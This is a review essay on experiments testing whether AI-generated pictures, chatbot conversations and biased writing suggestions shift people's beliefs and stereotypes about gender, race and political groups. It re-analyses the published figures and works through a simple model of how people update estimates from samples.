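### Does it matter whether people know that a model made the pictures?

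AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The label made no significant difference to the answers, whether the pictures were ordinary or more varied. They conclude that the effect came entirely from the content of the pictures.

That claim goes a little further than the evidence. An artist can invent an accountant just as a model can, so participants had no reason under either label to treat the pictures as evidence about real accountants. It would have been better to tell some participants that the pictures were photographs. If people discount invented pictures, that group's answers should have changed more. The test could also have missed a small effect of the label, for the same reason it could have missed a small effect of the White faces.

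In other tasks, an AI label can make a large difference. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot showed people twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants then saw another answer and could change their own. The researchers varied both the actual source of that answer and the source participants thought it had. The table shows how often people changed their answer when the two answers differed.

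| Real source of the other answer | Participants thought it came from AI | Participants thought it came from a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| A person | 32% | 11% |

People were two to three times as likely to give way when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI. They may have assumed, reasonably, that a computer could judge twelve faces in half a second better than they could. But a generated picture of an accountant isn't an estimate of how many accountants are men. That may be why the label mattered less for the pictures, although no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

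### Which face belongs to a financial manager?

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether generated pictures change people's idea of who typically does a job. They asked Stable Diffusion for colour headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they saw photographs of six people, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had balanced the photographs for age, attractiveness and how typical each person looked of their race. One group then looked at the AI-generated images of financial managers, three at a time, for 1.5 seconds, about as long as people spend on a picture when they scroll on a phone. The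 control group looked at fractals. Afterward, everyone did another 100 rounds.

| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
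| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

After seeing the AI pictures, people chose the White man 5.8 percentage points more often than before. The control group chose him 1.1 points less often, so the estimated effect of the pictures is 7 points (d = 0.46, 95% confidence interval 1 to 13 points). The pictures probably had some effect, but its size is very uncertain. Glickman and Sharot report finding the same result in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task, which is reassuring because the study was small.

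The Asian woman's loss accounted for more than half of the increase. The White woman and the Asian man, who each share one feature with most of the generated managers, lost almost nothing. This could mean that the pictures made both whiteness and maleness seem more typical of the job, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The clicks don't measure what share of financial managers people think are White men. According to the US figures, women are a majority of financial managers. If most of those women are White, a participant who wanted to be right as often as possible should have chosen the White woman every time. People chose her in only 15% of rounds, less often than they chose the Asian woman. They seem to have chosen by how the faces looked, which is what a measure of prototypes is meant to capture.

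The researchers also told participants that the pictures were AI-generated and briefly explained what Stable Diffusion is. The result therefore agrees with the finding by AlDahoul and colleagues that pictures can influence people who know where they come from. But the disclosure also made the experiment fairly transparent. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, since they answered a question about financial managers, saw pictures of financial managers who were nearly all White men, and then answered the same question again.

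The experiment compared the effect of a mostly White and male set of managers with that of fractals. Nobody saw an accurate or balanced set of managers, so we can only guess what effect a set with 44% men would have had. In the study by AlDahoul and colleagues, balanced pictures of accountants moved estimates in the opposite direction from all-male ones, so a more accurate set of managers might well have made people choose the White man less often than before.

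### Women as physicists and men as nurses

Sim and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,881 people to test whether pictures of workers can change a more general idea, the association between men and brilliance.

Participants used what looked like a working image generator. They picked prompts from a drop-down list in any order, and each prompt produced four pictures. These were drawn at random from a larger collection, so one memorable face couldn't explain the result. Six of the jobs were stereotypically male (architect, engineer, mathematician, physicist, scientist and software developer) and six were stereotypically female (flight attendant, hygienist, librarian, nurse, paralegal and receptionist).

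Everyone who saw workers saw 24 men and 24 women. In the stereotypic version, the men were engineers and the women were nurses, and the counter-stereotypic version swapped their jobs. Any difference between the groups who saw these two versions must therefore come from who did which job, not from the number of women.

The table shows the average IAT scores, where a higher score means a stronger association between men and brilliance.

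| Pictures of workers | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None, straight to the IAT | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four show the stereotypic sex | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four show the stereotypic sex | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two men and two women | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four show the other sex | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Neither stereotypic version raised scores. For the version in which all four pictures fit the stereotype, the upper end of the confidence interval was an increase of 0.16 standard deviations. Sim and colleagues suggest that the association was already strong before people saw any pictures, and that 48 pictures are too few to strengthen it. The first part is doubtful, because IAT scores can range from −2 to 2, so an average of 0.20 leaves plenty of room for an increase. The second is more plausible, since most adults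 have already seen many thousands of male engineers, in life and on screens.

Pictures with equal numbers of men and women didn't weaken the association either. In both experiments that tested such pictures, people who saw them showed a slightly stronger association than people who saw only objects, by 0.07 and 0.08 standard deviations. The 95% interval for the average of the two excludes any reduction larger than about 0.07 standard deviations. This matters for developers because they are much more likely to aim for equal numbers than to show every nurse as a man.

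After the IAT, participants in the first two experiments rated their agreement with eight statements about sex and intelligence, such as that you are more likely to find a man with a genius-level IQ than a woman with one. They also rated whether they associated genius and friendliness more with men or with women. In the first experiment, the pictures had no detectable effect on any of these answers.

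This result doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment with accountants, because participants answered different questions. Sim and colleagues didn't ask what percentage of physicists are women. Someone could raise their estimate of that percentage after seeing a dozen women physicists and still think that most geniuses are men.

### Who responded to the pictures?

Sim and colleagues looked for groups of people who responded more strongly to counter-stereotypic pictures. In the first experiment, the pictures seemed to influence people more if they often used image generators, and age made no difference. In the second, the pattern for frequent users was not significant, but the pictures seemed to influence older people more.

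The results for sex were similarly mixed. In the second experiment, women who saw counter-stereotypic pictures averaged 0.06 on the IAT, compared with 0.17 for women who saw only objects, while men's scores were almost the same in both groups. But the difference between men's and women's responses fell just short of significance (P = 0.06), and the first experiment found no such difference. When researchers test several characteristics in several experiments, one or two will often look important by chance. None of these patterns appeared in more than one experiment, so a developer shouldn't rely on them.

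In the first experiment, men who saw equal numbers of men and women in each job also scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are delicate and need men's protection. The difference between men's and women's responses was barely significant (P = 0.04), and the researchers had included the scale only as an exploratory measure, so the result may well be due to chance.

### Combining the three experiments

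All three experiments included a group that saw the counter-stereotypic pictures and a group that saw only objects. The effects were d = 0.29, 0.13 and −0.08, where a positive number means that the pictures weakened the association between men and brilliance. Sim and colleagues discuss these results separately and don't average them. The pooled estimate below is a new calculation from their published figures.

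Normally a pooled estimate gives more weight to more precise experiments. Here each group had about 170 people and each 95% confidence interval is 0.43 wide, so the three experiments deserve equal weight:

pooled d = (0.29 + 0.13 − 0.08) / 3 = 0.11

A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, which gives each experiment a standard error of 0.43 / 3.92 = 0.11. The standard error of an average of three such results is smaller by a factor of √3:

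pooled standard error = 0.11 / √3 = 0.063

95% interval = 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or about −0.01 to 0.24

The best guess is therefore a very small reduction, but the data are also compatible with no effect. A d of 0.11 is about 0.04 points on the IAT's own scale, so someone who would otherwise score 0.16 would score 0.12. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

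Even this estimate depends on the choice of baseline. Comparing the second experiment's counter-stereotypic group with the people who went straight to the IAT changes its d to 0.21. The pooled estimate then rises to 0.14, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.26, which just excludes zero. The people who saw only objects are the better baseline, because all three experiments included such a group and its members did the same task with the image generator.

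The three results also differ somewhat more than we would expect if the true effect were the same in each experiment, though chance could explain this (P = 0.06). If we allow the true effect to differ between experiments, the interval widens to roughly −0.10 to 0.32.

Sim and colleagues ran the third experiment in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration. They suggest that people were worn out by news about diversity programmes and AI, and so paid less attention to pictures that challenged a stereotype. That's possible, but they didn't measure whether participants were tired of the news. A simpler explanation is that the first experiment overestimated the effect, as first studies often do. That would also explain why each result was smaller than the last.

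### Choosing among generated pictures

People's beliefs and associations may influence what they do, including which AI-generated picture they choose to use. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied this choice in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, using five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults.

When more of the available pictures were stereotypical, people were more likely to choose a stereotypical one. Some of this would happen even if people chose at random. If three of four pictures of an engineer show men, a random choice will be a man 75% of the time. But participants' existing biases also contributed, much as Kay and colleagues found when people picked search results for a business presentation.

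Gao and colleagues also tested whether making people aware of stereotypes in AI-generated pictures helps. Awareness led people to correct their choices when the stereotype seemed harmful, but not when it seemed harmless. Most people making slides would probably consider a picture of a male engineer harmless. If so, a warning next to the pictures would do little to reduce the kind of skew that audits find most often, while changing the mix of pictures on offer would change what people choose even if they never thought about stereotypes.

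These choices also affect what everyone else sees. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated pictures circulate online.

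## Do stories, answers and suggestions written by language models change beliefs about social groups?

A language model can depict society to a user in three ways. It can make an explicit claim, such as "most nurses are women". It can portray a group incidentally, as in a story where every surgeon happens to be a man. Or it can suggest words, such as "he" when the user is writing about a surgeon. Experiments have found that model-written text can change people's opinions and, in one case, probably their beliefs about what a group of people thinks. But no experiment seems to have asked people to read such text and then estimate how many nurses or surgeons are women, as several of the experiments with pictures did.

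### Explicit claims

Chatbots can change people's political opinions by arguing with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations moved people's views by 9.4 percentage points on average, and the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move them by an estimated 15.9 points. In the most persuasive conditions, the chatbot made about 22 checkable factual claims per conversation.

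These figures describe views on political issues, and people's factual beliefs may not have changed by a similar amount. For example, someone could come to support quotas for women on company boards without changing their estimate of how many directors are women.

Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, tested claims about women more directly. They showed over 1,200 people in the United States ten short exchanges in the style of social media posts. The control group read only about neutral topics such as travel and pets. For everyone else, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype, such as that women are bad at science. Some of them then saw a neutral reply, others a reply saying that anyone can have the trait, and others a contrary fact, such as that women earn about half of all science and engineering bachelor's degrees. ChatGPT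 wrote the replies, and the researchers didn't check whether the facts were true.

Afterward, participants took an IAT that measured whether they linked men with careers and women with family, and answered five questions about their views on gender. Overall, the replies did little to reduce bias. After some of the replies, implicit bias was lower among older men but higher among younger people, especially women. Like the subgroup results in the experiments by Sim and colleagues, these patterns need replication before anyone relies on them.

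The IAT, which was about careers and family, also didn't match the claims in the replies very well. Those claims were about science, driving, assertiveness, emotional stability and dependence. Only dependence has much to do with careers and family, so the test could easily have missed a change in beliefs about the other topics.

### Does it matter whether a claim comes from AI?

In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to gendered statements when they think AI may have written them. They took 20 statements from Google's Spanish autocomplete, such as "men suppress their feelings", and mixed them with 20 that people had written about well-established facts, such as that women hold fewer positions of power. 122 Spanish speakers rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 5, in some cases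 after learning that AI had generated some of them.

This information made no significant difference to how much people agreed with the autocomplete statements. The median rating was 3 (neutral) with or without it. The comparison included 58 people who rated statements under both conditions, five days apart, so it could have missed a small effect. Participants also didn't know which statements came from AI, so they couldn't have known which ones to discount.

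Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less carefully than human writing, but equal ratings don't establish that. The experiment also doesn't test whether reading the statements changed anyone's beliefs, which would require a comparison with people who hadn't read them. Its result is consistent with the finding by AlDahoul and colleagues that labelling pictures as AI-generated made no significant difference.

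### A chatbot that plays a typical Republican

Users can also ask a model to speak as a member of a group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that the resulting characters are often stereotyped, particularly when they are nonbinary, Hispanic or Middle Eastern. A conversation with such a character falls between a claim and a portrayal, because the character is one invented person but the user may take its views as typical of the group.

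Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, provide the best evidence that model-written text can change a descriptive belief about a group. They asked 500 American Democrats and Republicans how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about environmentally friendly products. Each person then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played such a member, and predicted the answers again.

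Before the conversation, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, when in fact Republicans on average mildly supported them, at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. After the conversation, people's estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on that scale. The improvement was much larger among Democrats (d = 0.71) than among Republicans (d = 0.22).

The chatbots themselves exaggerated. The one playing a Republican scored 3.1 on the same questions, well below real Republicans, and the one playing a Democrat scored 4.6, compared with 4.1 for real Democrats. Lira Luttges and colleagues explain that an exaggerated portrayal can still make people's beliefs more accurate if those beliefs were even more exaggerated to begin with.

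This explanation works for Democrats but less well for Republicans. On average, Republicans' estimates of Democrats were off by only 0.24 standard deviations, while the chatbot's were off by 0.56, yet Republicans' estimates improved. Perhaps many individual Republicans guessed far too high or too low, and the conversation helped them even though the Republican average was nearly right. Or perhaps people answer more carefully after thinking about a topic for ten minutes.

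Everyone in that study talked to a chatbot from the other party, so there was no control group that could have settled this. The team's randomised experiments measured other things. In one, Democrats who had talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans 12 points more warmly on a 100-point scale than Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. In a later experiment, most of the added warmth had faded after a week. Beliefs probably changed too, since the conversations were about what Republicans think, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

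It's also unclear whether people need a conversation or just the information. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) compared a chatbot that spoke for another group with a document containing the same material, and found no significant difference in how much people changed. But the chatbot's estimated benefits for anxiety and for seeing the other group's perspective were medium to large, so the study may have been too small to detect them.

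### Character descriptions and stories

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to an incidental portrayal. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of young White men and women and picked the traits that best fitted their first impression of each. They then did the same for 24 new faces, this time with advice they believed came from an AI that had analysed each face. In two of the experiments, the advice was a short character description that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written from traits the researchers chose.

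The descriptions contained no general claims about men or women. But across the 24 faces, some participants saw men described with stereotypically masculine traits and women with stereotypically feminine ones, while others saw the reverse. The stereotypical descriptions made participants' choices more stereotypical than before. The counter-stereotypical descriptions reversed their original tendency, so they picked more feminine traits for men than for women.

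Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotypical advice has more influence. In the two experiments with GPT-3.5, the difference between men and women in people's choices was 51% as large as the difference in the descriptions when these were stereotypical, and 45% and 40% as large when they were counter-stereotypical. Chance could explain why these percentages differ. The measure also doesn't account for participants' leaning toward the stereotype before they got any advice. Those who saw counter-stereotypical descriptions therefore started further from the advice, and their choices may well have changed more.

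But the experiments don't show that anyone's beliefs about men and women changed. The description stayed on the screen while people chose, and in one experiment it usually contained words from the list of possible answers. Someone who has just read that a stranger is caring, and knows nothing else about them except their face, will naturally pick "caring". A further round with new faces and no advice would have been needed to test whether the advice affected people's beliefs about men in general.

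There is even less evidence about model-written stories. In *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?*, 321 college students listened to five AI-generated stories about civic life and afterward viewed members of the opposing political party more favourably. Emotional identification with characters from the other party seemed to account for the change. However, the stories were a deliberate attempt to reduce hostility, and the study mainly measured how students felt about opponents rather than what they thought opponents were like.

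Even two short stories may affect children's gender stereotypes. In *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), researchers read two short stories, written by people, to 336 children aged 6 to 11. In the stereotypical version, the boys loved maths and grew up to do jobs such as maths professor, while the girls loved reading and grew up to do jobs such as writer. The counter-stereotypical version swapped the boys' and girls' interests and jobs, and a control version replaced maths and reading with swimming and tennis. The children then took a simplified IAT.

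Children who heard the counter-stereotypical stories linked maths with boys significantly less than those who heard the stereotypical ones. The stereotypical stories also seemed to strengthen the link compared with the control stories. Stereotypical pictures of workers didn't have this kind of effect on adults in the experiments by Sim and colleagues. The comparison with the control stories is weaker evidence, though, because the researchers randomly assigned children to the stereotypical or counter-stereotypical stories but tested the control group later, so the control children could have differed in other ways.

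Block and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which six-year-olds coloured in a picture. Girls who coloured a girl solving a maths problem while a boy failed linked maths with boys less strongly. The reverse picture didn't strengthen the link, and neither picture affected boys. The two studies together are fairly good evidence that counter-stereotypical characters can weaken children's implicit associations for at least a few minutes, but much poorer evidence that stereotypical characters strengthen them.

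Children would probably react the same way if a model had written the stories, and parents already use models to write stories. In an audit by the University of Washington (2026), 41% of the characters in AI-written stories about talking animals were male and 2% were female, and *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines how bedtime stories change when a parent asks for one for a son instead of a daughter. But the stories in the experiment by Block and colleagues were entirely about who liked maths, and the children answered questions about this after each one, so they had much more to notice than they would in a story where a bear happens to be male.

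### Suggestions while writing

Suggestions differ from claims and stories because the user helps write the text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Using it affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey afterward.

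The main follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and views moved about half a point on a five-point scale toward the assistant's position, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

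AI writing suggestions may change people's views because people come to believe what they have written. But this can't be the full explanation, because Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that views shifted even among people who ignored the suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another explanation, based on interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then developed the suggested idea. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Writers could therefore follow a suggested line of thought whether or not they used the suggested words.

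The research on opinions leaves open whether suggestions affect how people see a social group. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write seven short stories each on a phone, from openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday". Most participants saw up to three suggested next words, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and the researchers steered these toward making the characters men or women. The table shows women's share of the characters whose sex the story revealed, calculated from the ratios in the paper.

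| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions for a man | Suggestions for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Detective's partner | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |

Suggesting a man made no significant difference, presumably because most people were going to write about a man anyway. Suggesting a woman made a large difference, but men still outnumbered women in all three stories. For the detective's partner and the president, participants also rejected suggestions of a woman more often than suggestions of a man. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested men and women equally often, about 25.5% of the detectives would be women, close to the real US figure of 26.3%.

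These percentages describe what people wrote, not what they believed afterward. The researchers later asked how participants' closest friends view men and women, but first had everyone watch a video of kittens for a minute to make the suggestions less likely to influence the answers. As a result, nobody has yet tested whether a person who accepts "she" for a doctor goes on to think that more doctors are women.

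### Why results on arguments don't carry over to portrayals

Readers can take a conclusion directly from an argument, but with an incidental portrayal they have to generalise from a few invented cases. Suppose a reader thinks that 30% of surgeons are women, and is about as sure of this as if they had met 20 surgeons, 6 of them women. If a chatbot they trust gives the figure as 10%, they may adopt it. If they instead read stories with four male surgeons and treat these as real people, their estimate should fall to 6/24, or 25%. If they give each invented surgeon a tenth of the weight of a real one, it should fall only to 6/20.4, or 29.4%.

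Readers may not be so careful. In the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, six generated pictures changed participants' estimates by much more than this reasoning would justify. People also know when a chatbot is arguing with them and can object, but a story about a lost dog in which the vet happens to be a man makes no argument. Such a portrayal could therefore influence readers more than its content warrants, or they might never notice the vet's sex.

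Researchers also can't study stories the way they study persuasive conversations. *Just the Facts* (2026), which examines how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, extracts every factual claim from the chatbot's messages and sorts the claims by type. This method would find no claims about surgeons in general in a story where every surgeon is a man, so a finding that more claims persuade more people can't be used to predict how the story affects readers' beliefs.

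An experiment could compare answers, stories and suggestions directly by using all three to convey the same false picture of surgeons, for example that only 10% are women. Some participants would read that figure in an answer, others would read stories with ten surgeons, one of them a woman, and others would write stories using suggested words that make one surgeon in ten a woman. All of them, along with a control group that had read about something else, would then estimate the real percentage.

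## Why do some experiments find large shifts and others none?

Estimates differed by about one standard deviation between people who saw six generated pictures of male accountants and people who saw a mixed set. But 48 generated pictures of physicists, nurses and other workers barely changed an implicit association. A page of search results moved estimates about familiar jobs only a quarter as much as estimates about Congress. We would expect some of this variation if people learn sensibly from what they see. The rest depends on how they recall and judge examples and how researchers asked the question.

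### Learning from a sample

The calculation about readers and surgeons follows a general formula. Suppose someone is as sure of their belief about a job as if they had met n₀ people who do it, and then counts k pictures, in which a share p of the people are women, as k more. If "prior" stands for their estimate before the pictures, then

new estimate = (n₀ × prior + k × p) / (n₀ + k)

The table applies this to 12 pictures, half of them of women.

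| | Familiar job | Unfamiliar job |
|---|---|---|
| Prior estimate of women's share | 20% | 30% |
| Strength of the prior (n₀) | 40 people | 4 people |
| Calculation | (8 + 6) / 52 | (1.2 + 6) / 16 |
| New estimate | 26.9% | 45% |

The same pictures raise one estimate by 7 percentage points and the other by 15. Rearranging the formula shows why:

change = k / (n₀ + k) × (p − prior)

The fraction is the weight the person gives the pictures, which is 23% for the familiar job and 75% for the unfamiliar one. The bracket is the difference between what the pictures show and what the person already believed. So the model predicts small changes for jobs that people know well, and no change for any job if the pictures match what they already believe. Stereotypical pictures often match people's existing beliefs, which could explain why they have had little effect in several experiments.

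Pictures that match a belief still make it firmer. If the person in the unfamiliar case first sees 20 pictures, 6 of them of women, their estimate stays at 30%, but n₀ rises from 4 to 24. The 12 balanced pictures would then raise the estimate to 36.7% instead of 45%. An experiment that measures people's estimates but not their certainty would not detect this.

### How much weight did people give the pictures?

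We can also use the formula to calculate the weight on the pictures. If two groups start with the same prior and see different sets of pictures, the prior cancels out, and the weight is the difference between the groups' estimates divided by the difference between the sets. For the accountants and other workers in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, we assume in the table that individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points.

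| Experiment | Difference between the sets | Difference between the estimates | Weight on the pictures | Implied strength of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, familiar jobs | 100 points | 7 points | 0.07 | 13 times the number of pictures |
| Rohrbach and colleagues, US legislators | 40 points | 11 points | 0.28 | 2.6 times the number of pictures |
| AlDahoul and colleagues, accountants and others | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.30 | 2.3 times the number of pictures |

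The last row means that people answered as if they had met only 14 accountants. That may be close to the true number for someone who rarely deals with accountants. If the pictures had been photographs of real accountants, the shift would have been reasonable.

But the pictures were generated, so they should have counted for much less. If a careful person counts each one as a tenth of a real person, 12 balanced pictures raise their estimate from 20% to 20.9% for the familiar job and from 30% to 34.6% for the unfamiliar one. The participants changed their answers far more than that.

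### Answers built from whatever comes to mind

L. J. Shrum, who studies consumers and television, argues that a few examples can influence people's judgments so much because most people rely on the examples that come to mind most easily, rather than going through everything they know. When an interviewer asks what percentage of workers are police officers, heavy viewers can easily recall plenty of them from television. *Specific Situations or Specific People?* (Meltzer and Schnauber, 2015) describes this explanation in detail.

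On this account, the relevant n₀ is the number of examples a person recalls in the few seconds before answering. Someone who has met forty accountants may recall only five of them, so six pictures seen a minute ago would outnumber the real accountants who come to mind.

The evidence for Shrum's account, that television raises people's estimates by making examples easier to recall, is decent but indirect. *Processes and Effects in the Construction of Social Reality* found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates and answered faster, as they should if examples come to mind more easily. The link between viewing and estimates also shrank when the analysis controlled for speed. However, people may answer quickly because they are confident, whatever the reason for their confidence. Busselle (1997) found signs that people who recall examples more easily give higher estimates, but found no relationship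 between television exposure and how easily people recalled examples. Without that relationship, Shrum's account can't explain television's influence.

Outside television research, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled experiments on how the ease of recalling something affects judgment. They found a medium-sized effect but argue that the feeling of ease may not fully explain the classic results.

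If people rely on whatever comes to mind first, television should influence their answers less when they think harder. To test this, Shrum told some students that their answers would be graded and discussed, and asked others to answer off the top of their heads. Television viewing was more closely related to answers among the students who answered quickly.

Meltzer and Schnauber tried something similar with a broader sample of 676 Germans. They asked participants to estimate four percentages related to crime, such as the share of offences that involve a weapon, and combined the estimates into an index. Asking people to take their time did not change the link between viewing and the index, although those people reported finding the questions harder.

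The strength of the association seemed to depend on how people took the survey. Each extra daily hour of television was associated with an index about 2.0 points higher in telephone interviews, 1.0 higher on self-completed questionnaires, and 0.5 higher in face-to-face interviews (not significantly different from zero). Telephone interviews are rushed, so this pattern fits Shrum's account. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to the three methods, so the groups might have differed in other ways.

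### Why don't people discount invented examples?

Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998), in *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions*, conclude from two experiments that viewers don't leave out fictional examples, such as a police officer from a television drama, when making estimates about the real world. They attribute television's influence to this failure. The influence diminishes when something draws people's attention to television before they answer, which suggests that viewers can discount fictional examples but usually don't think to.

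That explanation doesn't easily apply to generated pictures. Participants in two of the experiments had learned only minutes before answering that a model had made the pictures. They can hardly have forgotten this, yet the pictures still changed their answers.

*Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* offers a better explanation. It argues that people lack the ability to understand how a sample came about and correct for it, so a biased sample leads to a biased judgment. A participant may know that Stable Diffusion invented the six accountants in a set of images but not know how far to adjust the impression they left. If so, an "AI-generated" label won't help much, because people still won't know which way the sample is biased or by how much.

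### Why people overestimate small groups

People's estimates can also be far off for reasons unrelated to depictions. In polls published in 2022, the survey company YouGov asked Americans to guess the size of 43 groups. On average, they thought 30% of adults were gay or lesbian, when the true figure was about 3%. YouGov's 2025 follow-up with 3,906 people again found that respondents greatly overestimated the size of small groups.

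Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found that people overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones, whatever the topic. They do this even for the share of Americans who have a passport or own a washing machine, so the media may not be the reason they overestimate minority groups. When people are unsure of a proportion, they shift their answer toward what they would expect of proportions in general.

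A simple version of this rule uses log-odds, the logarithm of a group's share divided by everyone else's share:

log-odds of the answer = c × log-odds of the true share + (1 − c) × log-odds of a typical share

If people regard 50% as typical, the last term is zero. In the table, c is 0.25, which means people give their knowledge of the group only a quarter of the weight.

| Group | True share | Average answer in the YouGov polls | Answer from the formula |
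|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |
| Gay and lesbian people | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual people | 4% | 29% | 31% |

Because c was chosen to fit the answers for these three groups, the fit is partly circular. Still, a single value reproduces all three answers without assuming any influence from television or prejudice. A survey that finds people overestimate a minority's size is therefore poor evidence that depictions misled them.

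Randomised experiments mostly avoid this problem, because both groups adjust their answers in the same way. But the adjustment can hide part of a real change. With c at 0.25, someone whose underlying belief rose from 30% to 40% would change their answer only from 44.7% to 47.5%. So people who are very unsure may learn a lot from pictures but show little of it in their answers.

In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) object that people also misperceive groups when they look at them. In their experiments, people saw sets of faces that were 45% Black and judged that more than half were Black. Adjusting their answers toward 50% could not have pushed them above 50%. Kardosh and Sklar argue that members of a minority stand out, so people notice and remember more of them.

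Kardosh and Sklar found that people overestimated Black faces more than White faces when each made up 25% of a set. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, dispute that this difference is social. People overestimate rare things, even blue marbles among red ones, and only one experiment supported the claim that social knowledge adds to this effect. Kardosh and Sklar have since replicated that experiment with a preregistered design, which strengthens their claim.

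If Kardosh and Sklar are right, the p in the updating formula should be the share that people think they saw. They tested race and not sex, but a woman among engineers may stand out similarly, so a balanced set of engineers could look mostly female. That would help explain why counter-stereotypic and balanced pictures have often changed answers more than stereotypic ones.

### Are uncertain people easier to influence?

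In *How AI can distort human beliefs* (2023), the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argue that people take in new information most readily when they are uncertain. People tend to consult a model then, and it usually answers without expressing doubt. Once they feel they have an answer, they become less curious and harder to correct.

The start of this argument is consistent with the updating model, since uncertainty means a low n₀. Most of the evidence also fits the argument. Search results had a larger effect on estimates about Congress than on estimates about familiar jobs. Meltzer and Schnauber found a link between television and estimates about crime only among less educated people, though such people aren't necessarily less certain.

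People may rely on the media when they can't judge from people they know. A survey of 866 Americans in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (Eminente, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) is also consistent with this. White respondents who knew people of colour were more likely to overestimate how many lived in their neighbourhood or city, but knowing them made almost no difference to estimates for the whole country. National overestimates were associated mainly with the impression that the news often covers people of colour.

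But someone who believes that a group is large may also remember more coverage of it. The statistics are weak as well. To compare two sets of respondents, Eminente and colleagues randomly resampled each set's answers 1,000 times and tested the results as if they were 1,000 separate observations. This makes even a trivial difference look highly significant, so their tiny P values don't rule out chance.

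The best test is Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiment on unfamiliar trades such as peruker, for which n₀ should be very low. Suppose someone with an n₀ of 4 thinks that 60% of perukers are women, and then sees 12 pictures, 10% of which show women. Their estimate should fall to 22.5%, so they should say that a peruker is more likely to be a man. Hardly anyone who saw such pictures should have named a woman.

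After people saw the male-heavy pages, about 31% of answers were still "a woman", compared with about 36% before. Pages with equal numbers of men and women raised the figure from about 39% to 58%, slightly more than complete trust in the pictures would produce. In the next experiment, the male-heavy pages lowered the figure by 11 points, still much less than the model predicts. The same uncertain people learned a lot from one kind of page and little from the other, so uncertainty can't be the only thing that matters. Perhaps women stood out in trades that people had assumed were male, or perhaps many of those who first answered "a woman" were guessing and guessed again.

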